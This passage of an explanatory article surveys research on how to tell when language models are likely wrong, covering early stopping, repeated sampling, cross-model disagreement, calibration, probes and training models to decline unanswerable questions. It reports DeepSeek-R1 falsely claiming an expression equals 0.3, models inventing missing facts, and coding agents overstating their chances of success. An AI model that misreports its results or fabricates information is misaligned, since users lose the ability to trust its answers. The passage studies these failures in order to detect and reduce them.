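Drawing a hundred samples for every question takes a lot of compute, so developers use rules to stop early. One such rule stops sampling once the remaining votes can't change the winner. Suppose the budget is 40 samples, and after 30 the leading answer has 18 votes and the next has 7. Even if the second answer got all ten remaining votes, it would lose 18 to 17, so the software can stop.

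A cheaper rule stops once one answer is a fixed number of votes ahead. This is the closest counterpart to a tolerance in adaptive quadrature, since a larger required lead means more work before stopping. In the 30/50/20 example, ignoring the scattered answers, the probability that the wrong answer is first to lead the right one by $k$ votes is

$$\frac{1}{1 + (0.3/0.5)^k}.$$

When sampling stops at a lead of three, the probability of the wrong result is 82%, and stopping takes about ten samples on average. At a lead of five, the probability rises to 93%, and stopping takes about 21 samples. Setting a stricter tolerance by requiring a larger lead therefore makes the wrong result more likely here.

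Other rules stop a single chain of thought partway through. Some stop when the model's token probabilities indicate that further reasoning is unnecessary. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, found that such thresholds become unreliable when the questions change. Their own rules target questions that have no answer because information is missing. Models often express doubt while reasoning about these questions but answer anyway. They compared chains on 400 school maths problems with chains on the same problems after removing information, and listed 102 telltale phrases such as "impossible to determine".

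One of their rules works as follows.

1. Collect the model's chains on, say, 99 well-posed questions.
2. Every 250 tokens, divide the number of listed phrases so far by the number of tokens so far, and record the highest value that each chain reaches.
3. Sort the 99 highest values and take the 95th smallest as the threshold.
4. On a new question, make the same calculation every 250 tokens and stop the chain if it exceeds the threshold.

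If the new question is well-posed and comes from the same source as the 99, its highest value is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, so the rule wrongly stops at most 5% of such questions. The other rule estimates the usual gap between phrases and stops when the gaps become much shorter. It relies on an approximation for long chains and has no exact guarantee.

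The 5% bound is guaranteed on average, and nobody has to predict how users' questions might be faulty. But the bound limits only false alarms. A model that silently invents the missing number writes none of the phrases, so the rule lets its answer through. The rule also doesn't check whether an answer has settled, so it is more like a separate alarm than a form of refinement.

### Does more reasoning bring the answer closer?

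A longer chain acts like a finer grid only if more reasoning usually brings the answer closer to the truth. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 Apple study by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, tested this with puzzles of adjustable size. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves. A simulator checked every move, and each model had 25 attempts at each size.

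As the puzzles grew, accuracy fell and then collapsed to nearly zero. The models, which included DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at first wrote longer reasoning chains for larger puzzles. Near the point of collapse, the chains began to shorten, even though most were well below the token limit. They shortened most for o3-mini and less for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

On competition mathematics, longer solutions tend to go with harder problems. But if length rises and then falls as problems get harder, a short chain can mean that the puzzle was easy or that it was far too hard, which makes length ambiguous as a warning signal. By contrast, an adaptive routine given a function it can't handle keeps subdividing until it reaches its limit, then reports that it did.

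In a 2025 reply called *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Alex Lawsen pointed out that some of the puzzles were impossible. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under restrictions on who may be left with whom, and there is no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three. Lawsen also argued that listing the moves for large Hanoi puzzles takes more text than the models could write, and that the models sometimes wrote that they were cutting the list short. When asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one.

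The objection about length is right for the largest puzzles. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, which won't fit in 64,000 tokens if each move takes at least two. But length can't explain the failures at eight disks, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempted solutions were already almost always wrong even though the puzzle takes only 255 moves.

A small, constant error rate could explain much of the collapse. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, independently, it completes five disks (31 moves) 73% of the time, eight disks (255 moves) 8% of the time, and ten disks almost never. The models may therefore have had the right method but made occasional mistakes in carrying it out. Users would still need a warning, because an answer with one wrong move is still wrong, but the remedy would be to let the model run code.

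The study tested models from early 2025, and its result does not establish a general limit on reasoning. In the AI Security Institute's 2026 experiments with token budgets, for example, newer models solved more hard mathematics problems when they had ten times as many tokens. A user still can't tell from these results whether the extra tokens helped on a particular question.

Longer reasoning sometimes hurts. *OMEGA* (Dziri, 2025), a report on a mathematics benchmark from the research institute Ai2, found that in about 38% of its wrong responses, DeepSeek-R1 had reached the right answer earlier in the chain and then reasoned its way out of it. Some chains used more than 10,000 tokens on failed attempts at verification. Shojaee and colleagues saw something similar in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On Hanoi puzzles with up to four disks, the solutions it considered early in a chain were right more often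 than the later ones, but with five to seven disks, the later ones were right slightly more often.

If a model is right 60% of the time, correcting 38% of its errors would raise its accuracy to about 75%. Stopping sooner cannot capture all of that gain, because a rule that accepts the first answer also cuts off chains that start with a wrong answer and later correct it. Choosing which chains to stop would require a way to identify the right answer when it appears. If a checker exists, it can test each interim answer and keep the first that passes. Without a checker, a late change of answer is at most a reason to suspect an error.

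The opposite pattern is harder to spot. On puzzles beyond their limit, the models often fixed on an early wrong answer and spent the rest of the chain on it. A check that treats a settled answer as a sign of success would have missed these failures.

### Repeated runs on easy questions

Repetition is more informative when a model can solve a question but doesn't do so every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on simple tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. This Google DeepMind benchmark, released on 24 November 2026, has 544 questions in 136 families. Each family has an original question and three variants with the same logic but different wording, objects or layout. A model attempts each of the four versions four times and gets credit for the family only if all 16 answers are right (Faisal,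 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

The five best models got 96 to 98% of single attempts right, but passed only 85.8% of families on average. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on families. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7% of families, and the weakest of the 18 models passed 18.6%.

If Astra had an independent 2.2% chance of error on every attempt, it would get all 16 right in only $0.978^{16}$, or 70%, of families. It did so in 92.4%, so its errors must cluster in particular families. In families where it made any error, it averaged between four and five out of 16. This clustering makes repeated runs more useful as a warning, because two or three attempts at a question will often miss a rare random slip but are more likely to expose a recurring weakness. The average could still include individual versions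 that the model gets wrong every time, and repeating those would give no warning.

The failure rates are higher than a user would see on ordinary simple questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts. The questions also aren't trivial for people. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, lower than the leading models' scores.

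More reasoning helped much less with images than with text and symbols, and 73% of the wrong answers came from errors of visual perception. These were mainly misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of the wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%), according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. A plausible explanation is that a longer chain starts from the same misreading of the picture, so extra reasoning would be like calculating with more digits from a faulty measurement.

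### Asking a different model

Since every vote from one model shares that model's mistakes, another option is to collect votes from several. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turn this into a score. They take a target model and a few others of similar size, sample answers from each, and compute how similar the answers are in meaning, from 0 to 1. Then

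$$\begin{aligned}
\text{self-disagreement} &= 1 - \text{average similarity among the target's own answers}\\
\text{total uncertainty} &= 1 - \text{average similarity between the target's answers and the others'}\\
\text{cross-model part} &= \text{total uncertainty} - \text{self-disagreement}.
\end{aligned}$$

Subtracting the self-disagreement leaves the part that repeated runs of the target can't reveal. The table applies the formulas to three invented cases with four other models, scoring each pair of answers as identical (1) or unrelated (0). In all three cases, the target gives the same answer every time.

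| Target's answer | Other models | Self-disagreement | Cross-model part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | One agrees, three differ | 0 | 0.75 |
| Wrong | All agree | 0 | 0 |
| Right | One agrees, three differ | 0 | 0.75 |

The first row shows a confident error that the method catches but that voting and semantic entropy would both have missed. This is like running a second integration routine with different sample points, one of which happens to fall inside the spike.

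Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. They gave each measure ten samples, all from the target for self-disagreement and two from each of the five models for total uncertainty. Averaged over the models, total uncertainty had the higher AUROC on every task, by 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. The cross-model part separated right answers from wrong ones best where the target was most consistent. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest self-disagreement, it was clearly higher for the wrong ones. On short factual questions, total uncertainty raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it still missed many errors.

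The gain was small on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems and the only mathematics in the main tests. When the models answered only the 80% of questions with the lowest uncertainty scores, they got 54.2% right using total uncertainty and 54.8% using self-disagreement alone. But averaged over all levels of coverage, total uncertainty reduced the error rate from 39% to 34%. The tests also used mostly small models without long chains of thought, so the results are only suggestive for current reasoning models.

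The method misses the error in the second row of the table. If all the models learned the same misconception from similar training data, they agree on it and the score is zero. The choice of models therefore matters a great deal. In MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, Hamidieh says that picking models from different companies worked better than the more complex approaches the team tried. But different companies still train on much of the same internet, and rewording experiments have found questions on which many models stay wrong when the wording changes.

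The third row is a false alarm, which is most likely when the target model can answer a question that the others can't. Hamidieh and colleagues found that the cross-model part worked worst on tasks where different models succeeded on different questions. It also worked poorly on summarisation, because two good summaries can differ a lot. It worked best where one answer was correct and the models usually found it, so that they agreed when they were right and gave different answers when they were wrong. Questions at the edge of the best model's competence are unlikely to fit that pattern, because weaker models will often disagree with it when it is right.

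## What do a model's stated confidence and internal states reveal about its errors?

Asking a model how likely its answer is to be right takes much less computation than sampling many answers or consulting several models. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked this of five reasoning models and six ordinary chat models, without training them to report their confidence. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

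That nine-point gap combines errors in both directions. The table compares GPT-4o, a chat model, with o3, a reasoning model, on two sets of exam questions.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Law-school logic puzzles | 36% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | School reading comprehension | 93% | 79% |
| o3 | Law-school logic puzzles | 97% | 82% |
| o3 | School reading comprehension | 98% | 76% |

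GPT-4o was far too confident on the puzzles, which it mostly got wrong, and underconfident on the reading questions. Both sets were easy for o3, and it was underconfident on both. Psychologists described this pattern in people in the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect.

### Why hard questions get too much confidence

Exams differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built a task in which they could vary the difficulty and keep the kind of question the same. They give the model a person's sex and an age that the person has already reached, for example an American man who has lived to at least 25. The model guesses his age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The narrower the range, the harder the question. If the guess is $k$ and the range is $r$ years, US life tables give the true probability:

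$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,q_i.$$

Here $S_i$ is the probability that the person reaches age $i$, and $q_i$ is the probability that someone who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. For the one-year range, the models stated 34.2% on average and the true figure was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, they stated 80.5% and the true figure was 92.0%.

A noisy estimate of difficulty is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose half the questions in a set are hard, with a 20% chance of a right answer, and half are easy, with an 80% chance. The model classifies questions of either kind correctly only 75% of the time. Three-quarters of the questions it classifies as hard are therefore hard, so its chance of answering one of them correctly is 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 80% = 35%. For questions it classifies as easy, the chance is 65%. A model that states these figures as its confidence is perfectly calibrated.

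Suppose a researcher sorts the same questions by their true difficulty. On the hard ones, the model's average confidence is 0.75 × 35% + 0.25 × 65% = 42.5%, more than double the true 20%. On the easy ones it is 57.5%, well below the true 80%. This happens even though the model has no bias. It can only mistake a hard question for an easier one and an easy question for a harder one, so its mistakes about difficulty move its confidence towards the middle.

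Noise doesn't fully explain the life-expectancy results, however. In the example, the errors cancel out on average, but the six chat models stated an average confidence of 66.5% when the true chance was 52.8%, so they were biased as well as noisy. The reasoning models had almost no overall bias, stating an average of 53.5% when the true chance was 54.2%. They also adjusted much better to the range. For every ten points of added difficulty, overconfidence grew by 1.7 points for the reasoning models and 7.3 for the chat models. For Claude Haiku 3 it grew by almost ten points, so its confidence hardly responded to the range.

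Some of the reasoning models may have memorised the life tables. An automated judge found strong evidence of this in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of o3's. It found almost none for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, yet their overconfidence grew by only 1.8 and 3.3 points per ten, so memorisation probably isn't the main reason for the difference.

The hard-easy effect makes stated confidence less useful as a warning, because confidence is most inflated on hard questions, where a warning matters most. Subtracting nine points from every confidence score would correct the average, but confidence would still be too high on hard questions and even lower than it is now on easy ones.

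### Longer reasoning and second opinions

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang et al., 2026) tested whether more reasoning makes models' stated confidence better match their accuracy by running Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning settings. On GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, moving from the low to the high setting raised accuracy by 10.8% and reduced calibration error by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, which has short factual questions, accuracy rose only a little and calibration error rose by much more. The models also became more confident in their wrong answers.

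The improvement on GPQA may reflect higher accuracy rather than more informative confidence. If a model always states 85% confidence, raising its accuracy from 60% to 70% cuts its calibration error from 25 points to 15, even though its confidence is no more informative. Mei and colleagues found that calibration error was closely tied to accuracy for three of the four models in their wider comparison, which is expected if confidence stays high regardless of accuracy. The link was weaker for the fourth, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

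*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar split between reasoning and recall. Reasoning training improved the calibration of stated confidence on reasoning-heavy tasks but made models much less likely to answer "I don't know" to factual questions. A plausible explanation is that a long chain of reasoning lets a model recheck a calculation but can't supply a fact the model never learned.

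More reasoning may be more useful when its purpose is to criticise the answer. Mei and colleagues gave a model's chain of thought to a new session and asked it to look for flaws. In one example, a model had dated a commission by the artist Jasper Johns to 1961 instead of 1969, with 75% confidence. The new session flagged the chain's reliance on biographical guesses and lowered the confidence to 20%. Across three difficult benchmarks, asking for flaws reduced the average calibration error, while a neutral request to reconsider increased it slightly. The criticism improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

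Since these models were overconfident, any prompt that lowers their confidence on every answer would improve calibration, whether or not the flaws they find are real. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) shows how indiscriminate a model's self-criticism can be. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet reviewed its own solutions in a separate session, it flagged an illogical step in all 13 questions where human reviewers had confirmed one, but also in 40 of the other 56. DeepSeek-R1 flagged both of its confirmed cases and a much smaller share of the others (34 of 170), although two confirmed cases are very few to judge by.

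Smaller models can err in the other direction. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) tested models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output and found that they were much better at recognising correct reasoning as helpful than incorrect reasoning as unhelpful.

### Forecasts before an attempt

With a good forecast, a model could skip an attempt that would fail. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked models to estimate their chance of success before and after answering a question. On mathematics, the AUROC of Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence rose from 0.50 (chance) before answering to 0.79 afterwards, while GPT-5.4's rose only from 0.72 to 0.75. Both improved by 0.04 on factual questions, but on logic Claude's AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.70. So, on short questions, a judgement made after the answer is usually somewhat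 better than a forecast.

On long tasks the advantage may disappear. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents, which are models that complete tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. The study used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, each of which can take an agent up to about 15 minutes. A separate session of the same model estimated the chance of success, either from the task description and the existing code or after seeing the finished changes. In a third version, the reviewer's prompt included an instruction to look for bugs before giving an estimate. The table shows the average estimate, with the AUROC in brackets.

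| Model | Tasks solved | Forecast | Review | Bug-hunting review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

Every estimate is far too high. The forecasts ranked successes above failures slightly better than the ordinary reviews did, even though the reviewers had more information. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant, but they are all in the same direction.

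Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from what makes the task hard. In one task involving a browser's dark mode, the forecast chance of success was 45% because the agent would need an exact setting name that it couldn't look up. The reviewer saw tidy code with logic that seemed sound and put the chance at 82%, but the code failed. The reviewers couldn't run anything, so these results don't show how well an agent would judge its work after testing it.

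Looking for bugs sometimes exposes a real fault. In another task where the fix failed, the ordinary reviewer gave the one-line change an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25% after identifying that a later function would still drop the new field. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the bug-hunting prompt lowered estimates about equally, by 11 points on successes and 12 on failures, so it added no information about which fixes would work. Claude Opus 4.5's estimates fell by 8 points on successes and 16 on failures, which suggests that some of its criticism was correct.

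Estimates made partway through a task were no more reliable. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters. It fell about as much on tasks the agent went on to solve, so a user could not treat the drop as a warning of failure.

This kind of drift can make a signal with no predictive value score well. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that confidence at each step should predict whether the whole task will succeed, and that pooling scores from all steps mixes real predictive ability with the effects of task length and difficulty. Suppose an agent's confidence starts at the same level in every run and drops by one point per step, and that successful runs take 20 steps and failed ones 60. At any given step, confidence is the same in both kinds of run, so it doesn't help predict the outcome.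 But two-thirds of the steps in failed runs come after step 20, when confidence is lower than it ever gets in a successful run. The pooled AUROC is therefore 2/3 + 1/6, or about 0.83.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, avoided this problem by scoring each step separately. They asked ten models for a new estimate after every action on 499 programming tasks. All were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked, whereas Kaddour and colleagues saw the reverse in Claude Opus 4.5. One difference is that Barkan and colleagues asked the working model itself, while Kaddour and colleagues had a separate session look for signs of trouble. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling success from failure at the end than at the first step. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

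Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models act sensibly on their forecasts. They offered each model a series of nine programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, with a 50% chance that the model could do the work. Accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. A model that took only the half it was more confident about, and succeeded on 60% of those, would earn 10 cents per offer, so even a weak forecast can be useful if the model is willing to decline work. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates, but the estimates were too high, so many accepted too much work. After a few failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptances to about half and its profits rose, although it hadn't become any better at telling which contracts it could complete.

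### Doubt in the chain of thought

In *Stop Before You Fail*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested four open models on competition mathematics and found that when the models failed a question, they always gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Prompting them to say when they couldn't solve a question had almost no effect. GPT-OSS-20B also did worse than chance when asked, after answering, to label its own answer true or false. It labelled 46% of its wrong answers false, and 57% of its right ones. The labelling prompt seems to have called for an immediate verdict, so this result may understate how well the model could judge its answers with time to check.

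The chains were more informative. For each model, Zhang and colleagues collected phrases such as "no mistake" and "I'm not 100% sure", kept those whose frequency best predicted whether the answer was right, and sorted them into confident and uncertain. When uncertain phrases outnumbered confident ones near the end of a chain, the answer was wrong every time for all four models. When most of the phrases were confident, the answer was right 80 to 98% of the time, depending on the model.

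They then turned this into a rule for stopping early. The rule divides a chain into, say, 50 equal stages and calculates the share of stages so far in which uncertain phrases are more common than confident ones. If that share exceeds a threshold, the rule classifies the question as beyond the model's competence. On 1,055 programming problems, the rule identified with 97 to 100% accuracy which ones the models would fail, after 2% of the chain.

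Performance in practice will probably fall short of those figures. Zhang and colleagues chose the phrases by how well they matched right and wrong answers, so a fair test needs different questions. The 2% mark also can't be located until the chain ends, because its total length isn't known before then. Xie and colleagues' rule for questions with missing information avoids this problem by checking every 250 tokens. Still, it is plausible that a chain can contain signs of trouble that never appear in the final answer, which is useful because anyone who can read the chain can look for them.

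### What probes can read

Zhang and colleagues also trained linear probes on the activations at the last token of each question, before any reasoning, to predict whether the model would solve it. They mixed several mathematics benchmarks, balanced the solved and unsolved questions, and randomly assigned 80% to training and 20% to testing. The probes were right on 97 to 99% of the test questions.

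With this design, a probe can score well without detecting anything about the model's competence. Suppose the mixture contains 500 school problems, of which the model solves 95%, and 500 expert problems, of which it solves 5%. A probe that recognised only which set a question came from would be 95% accurate. But it would give no warning about the 25 school problems the model fails, and it would wrongly reject the 25 expert problems the model can solve. A random split doesn't prevent this, because both kinds of problem appear in training and testing.

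Training and testing on one benchmark at a time removes this clue, and accuracy falls. On GSM8K's school maths problems, accuracy was between 70 and 89%, depending on the model and the classifier. On Humanity's Last Exam it stayed between 89 and 96%, but that test covers many subjects, so a probe could still do well by detecting which ones the model is bad at. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may partly detect how difficult a question is.

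They also trained probes on Humanity's Last Exam and tested them on GSM8K and AIME competition problems. The probes caught 90 to 100% of the questions the models failed. But a probe that rejected every question would catch 100%, and the results don't include how many solvable questions these probes rejected.

Other probes have performed much worse. The one that Lugoloobi and colleagues trained had an AUROC of only 0.64 at GPT-OSS-20B's high reasoning setting. Kale's results are similarly modest. Kale trained a separate probe for each model and dataset, so recognizing a question's dataset could not improve a probe's score, and kept right and wrong answers each to at most 65% of the examples. The table shows the average AUROC for five open models.

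| Questions | Probe before answering | Distilled probe before answering | Probe after answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Logic | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

The distilled probe uses activations from before the model answers, but Kale trained it to predict the after-answer probe's output rather than whether the answer was right. That output is a probability, so it carries more detail than a right-or-wrong label. The distilled probe recovered much of the benefit of waiting for the answer, with less than half the compute.

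On the same questions, ordinary probes had a higher AUROC than the models' stated confidence, by 0.05 to 0.11 before the answer and by 0.07 to 0.15 after it. The probes also had lower calibration error, but that is weaker evidence of hidden information. A probe learns from answers already marked right or wrong, and anyone with those marks could also correct a model that states, say, 90% confidence when it is right 70% of the time. That correction would improve calibration but not AUROC, so the probes' higher AUROC means they used information that the stated confidence missed.

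Part of what the probes detect may be a property of the question. A probe could learn that models often get certain topics wrong, and a classifier that reads only the question's text might learn the same. This explanation is less convincing for the gains after answering, when the activations also reflect the model's own work. So the activations probably hold information about errors that models leave out of their stated confidence, but not enough to rely on. Even at an AUROC of 0.76, the best in the table, the probe ranks a wrong answer above a right one in about a quarter of pairs.

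## Why do models answer anyway, and can training teach them to decline?

A model can also express doubt in its chain of thought but omit it from its answer. Xie and colleagues used this pattern in their stopping rule for questions with missing information, and other researchers have measured how common it is.

### Noticing the problem and answering anyway

One competition problem defines an operation by $a \otimes b = a^2/b$ and asks for $[(1 \otimes 2) \otimes 3] - [1 \otimes (2 \otimes 3)]$, which is −2/3. Without the formula, the question has no answer. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show a model that was given this version, treated the operation as addition and answered 0.

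They gave five open reasoning models 1,000 maths problems with flaws of this kind. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if information was missing, but they did so on only 18 to 52% of the problems. On 17 to 29%, they invented the missing information and gave an answer. On the remaining 31 to 54%, they were still reasoning when they reached the limit of 10,000 tokens. Some of the invented details may have been memorised, because the models could have seen the original problems in training. One such detail was a shipping charge of $9.99, which is specific enough that it may come from the original problem.

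To test whether the models had noticed the flaws, Liu and colleagues interrupted the failed chains at many points and asked for an immediate answer. In 53 to 85% of the chains that ran out of tokens, and 19 to 47% of those that ended in an invented answer, the model correctly replied "I don't know" when interrupted. One such reply seems to have been enough for a chain to count, and long chains gave the model many chances to produce one. On average, the models declined at only 6 to 37% of the interruptions, compared with 70 to 87% in chains that ended in a refusal. So the models often expressed doubt at some point in a failed chain but usually didn't do so consistently.

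*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures separately whether models notice that a question lacks information and whether they decline to answer it. A language model read each chain of thought and recorded whether the reasoning model had noticed the missing information, and human annotators validated these judgements. The table shows the results for two open reasoning models on such questions.

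| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen3-30B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't notice | 54.7% | 47.1% |
| Noticed but didn't decline | 26.7% | 31.8% |
| Noticed and declined | 18.6% | 21.1% |

When their chain of thought mentioned a gap, these models declined only about 40% of the time. But in the largest group of questions, the chain never mentioned the gap, so turning every expressed doubt into a refusal would not help with those questions.

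### Does reasoning training make it worse?

AbstentionBench (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets of answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable ones lack context, rest on a false premise, depend on out-of-date information or have no known answer. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models from six families with their instruction-tuned versions on 500 AbstentionBench questions and 500 school maths questions, some with a number removed. Developers train the instruction-tuned versions to follow requests but not to write long chains of reasoning.

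The reasoning models did worse on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, while the instruction-tuned versions did better on the unanswerable ones. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that reasoning training damages the ability to decline. But their main statistic is the gap in performance between the two kinds of question, and reasoning training can widen that gap just by improving answers to answerable questions.

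In the four models that were later trained further, reasoning chains averaged 1,261 tokens on unanswerable questions and 1,055 on answerable ones. Across the wider set of models, the evidence that unanswerable questions lead to longer chains is weak, with a probability of 85%. It is clearer that much of the reasoning is wasted, because the models identified the missing information within roughly the first quarter of the chain and kept going, although the prompt had told them to stop as soon as they found something missing.

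Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested 83 people. They spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, and recognised the unanswerable ones more reliably than any of the reasoning models did. The comparison somewhat favours the people, because they saw examples of both kinds of question first and then chose between "answerable" and "not definitively answerable", while the models had to decline in their own words.

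### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) attributes models' guessing to the way developers grade them. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A model with probability $p$ of being right expects $p$ points from answering and zero from declining, so it should answer however small $p$ is.

Now suppose a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. The expected score from answering is

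$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

This is above zero when $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p > t$. Answering is therefore worthwhile only when the model's chance of being right exceeds the threshold. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1 point, 75% needs 3 points (the paper misprints this as 2), and 90% needs 9 points.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, gave no credit for "I don't know". These nine would rank a model that gets 60% right and 40% wrong above one that gets 58% right and declines the rest. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit but could still score an honest "I don't know" below an answer with invented details. Kalai and colleagues want mainstream benchmarks to state in each question's instructions how confident a model should be before answering and what the penalty is for a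 wrong answer. Without a stated confidence threshold, both cautious and bold answering are reasonable.

Reinforcement learning usually creates the same incentive, because it rewards correct answers and treats refusals and errors alike. This explains why models guess on hard questions better than why they answer flawed ones, since no guess can be right if the question has no answer. But Gu and colleagues point out that reasoning training generally assumes a valid solution exists. A model trained only on solvable problems is never rewarded for declining.

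### Rewarding refusals on flawed questions

If that explanation is right, adding flawed questions to the training and rewarding refusals on them should help a lot. When Gu and colleagues tried this, the share of questions with missing information that Qwen3-30B-Thinking declined rose from 21.1% to 63.6%, and the DeepSeek model's share rose from 18.6% to 52.7%.

They then changed the order of the reasoning. In their method, Judge-Then-Solve, the model must first check the question for missing information and write a verdict of "answerable" or "unanswerable". If the verdict is "unanswerable", it must stop and decline. With this method, the DeepSeek model declined 88.5% of the flawed questions and Qwen declined 72.4%. When they noticed a flaw, both models declined at least 99% of the time, mostly because the training rewards a response with an "unanswerable" verdict only if it stops there. The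 remaining failures occur when the model doesn't notice the flaw, which still happens on 27% of Qwen's flawed questions.

For Qwen, a prompt did almost as well as the training. When Gu and colleagues told the original model to check for missing information first, it detected 72.8% of the flaws and declined 65.8% of the questions. The prompt worked less well on DeepSeek, which declined 52.7%. Judge-Then-Solve also reduced correct answers on sound questions, from 91.8% to 86.8% for DeepSeek and from 97.5% to 93.4% for Qwen.

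Tsvilodub and colleagues instead reward a model for stopping soon after it notices the problem. If a chain has $n$ sentences and first mentions missing information in sentence $k$, the reward is

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times \text{correct} - 0.5 \times \frac{n-k}{n},$$

where "correct" is 1 if the model rightly declines and 0 otherwise. A model that notices in sentence 10, continues to sentence 40 and then declines gets 0.625. If it stops at sentence 12, it gets 0.917. The model could also raise its reward by mentioning the problem later, but Tsvilodub and colleagues checked and found that this didn't happen. Across four small models, the method raised the share of unanswerable questions declined by about 15 to 18 percentage points and shortened chains by 44%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points, compared with 9 points for a simple penalty on length.

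None of this teaches a model to decline questions that are sound but too hard for it. For sound questions, Gu and colleagues set the reward at 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for declining. Even a wrong answer scores higher than declining, so the training discourages declining on hard questions even more than ordinary training does.

### Training models to give up

*Knowing When to Quit* (Guan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies hard questions directly, mainly with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. When asked to make 0.3 from 1, 5, 6, 8 and 9, DeepSeek-R1 produced an expression that equals 0.6 and claimed it equals 0.3.

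Their training method, CaRL, gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. By the formula above, a penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile only when the model has more than a 50% chance of being right.

The reward alone can fail to teach a model to decline, because a model that almost never declines has little chance to learn that declining gets a higher reward than a wrong answer. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If all eight responses are wrong, each gets −1, so none is above average and there is nothing to reinforce. CaRL therefore copies each failed attempt, keeps the reasoning and replaces the final answer with an apology and a summary of the progress made. The copy gets a reward of 0. The group now has eight rewards of −1 and eight of 0, with an average of −0.5,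 so the algorithm reinforces the refusals and discourages the wrong answers.

Adding a refusal for every failure might seem likely to make the model too timid, but the averages prevent this. If $k$ of $G$ original attempts are right, the group has $k$ rewards of 1, $G-k$ of −1 and $G-k$ of 0, so the average is

$$\frac{k-(G-k)}{k+2(G-k)} = \frac{2k-G}{2G-k}.$$

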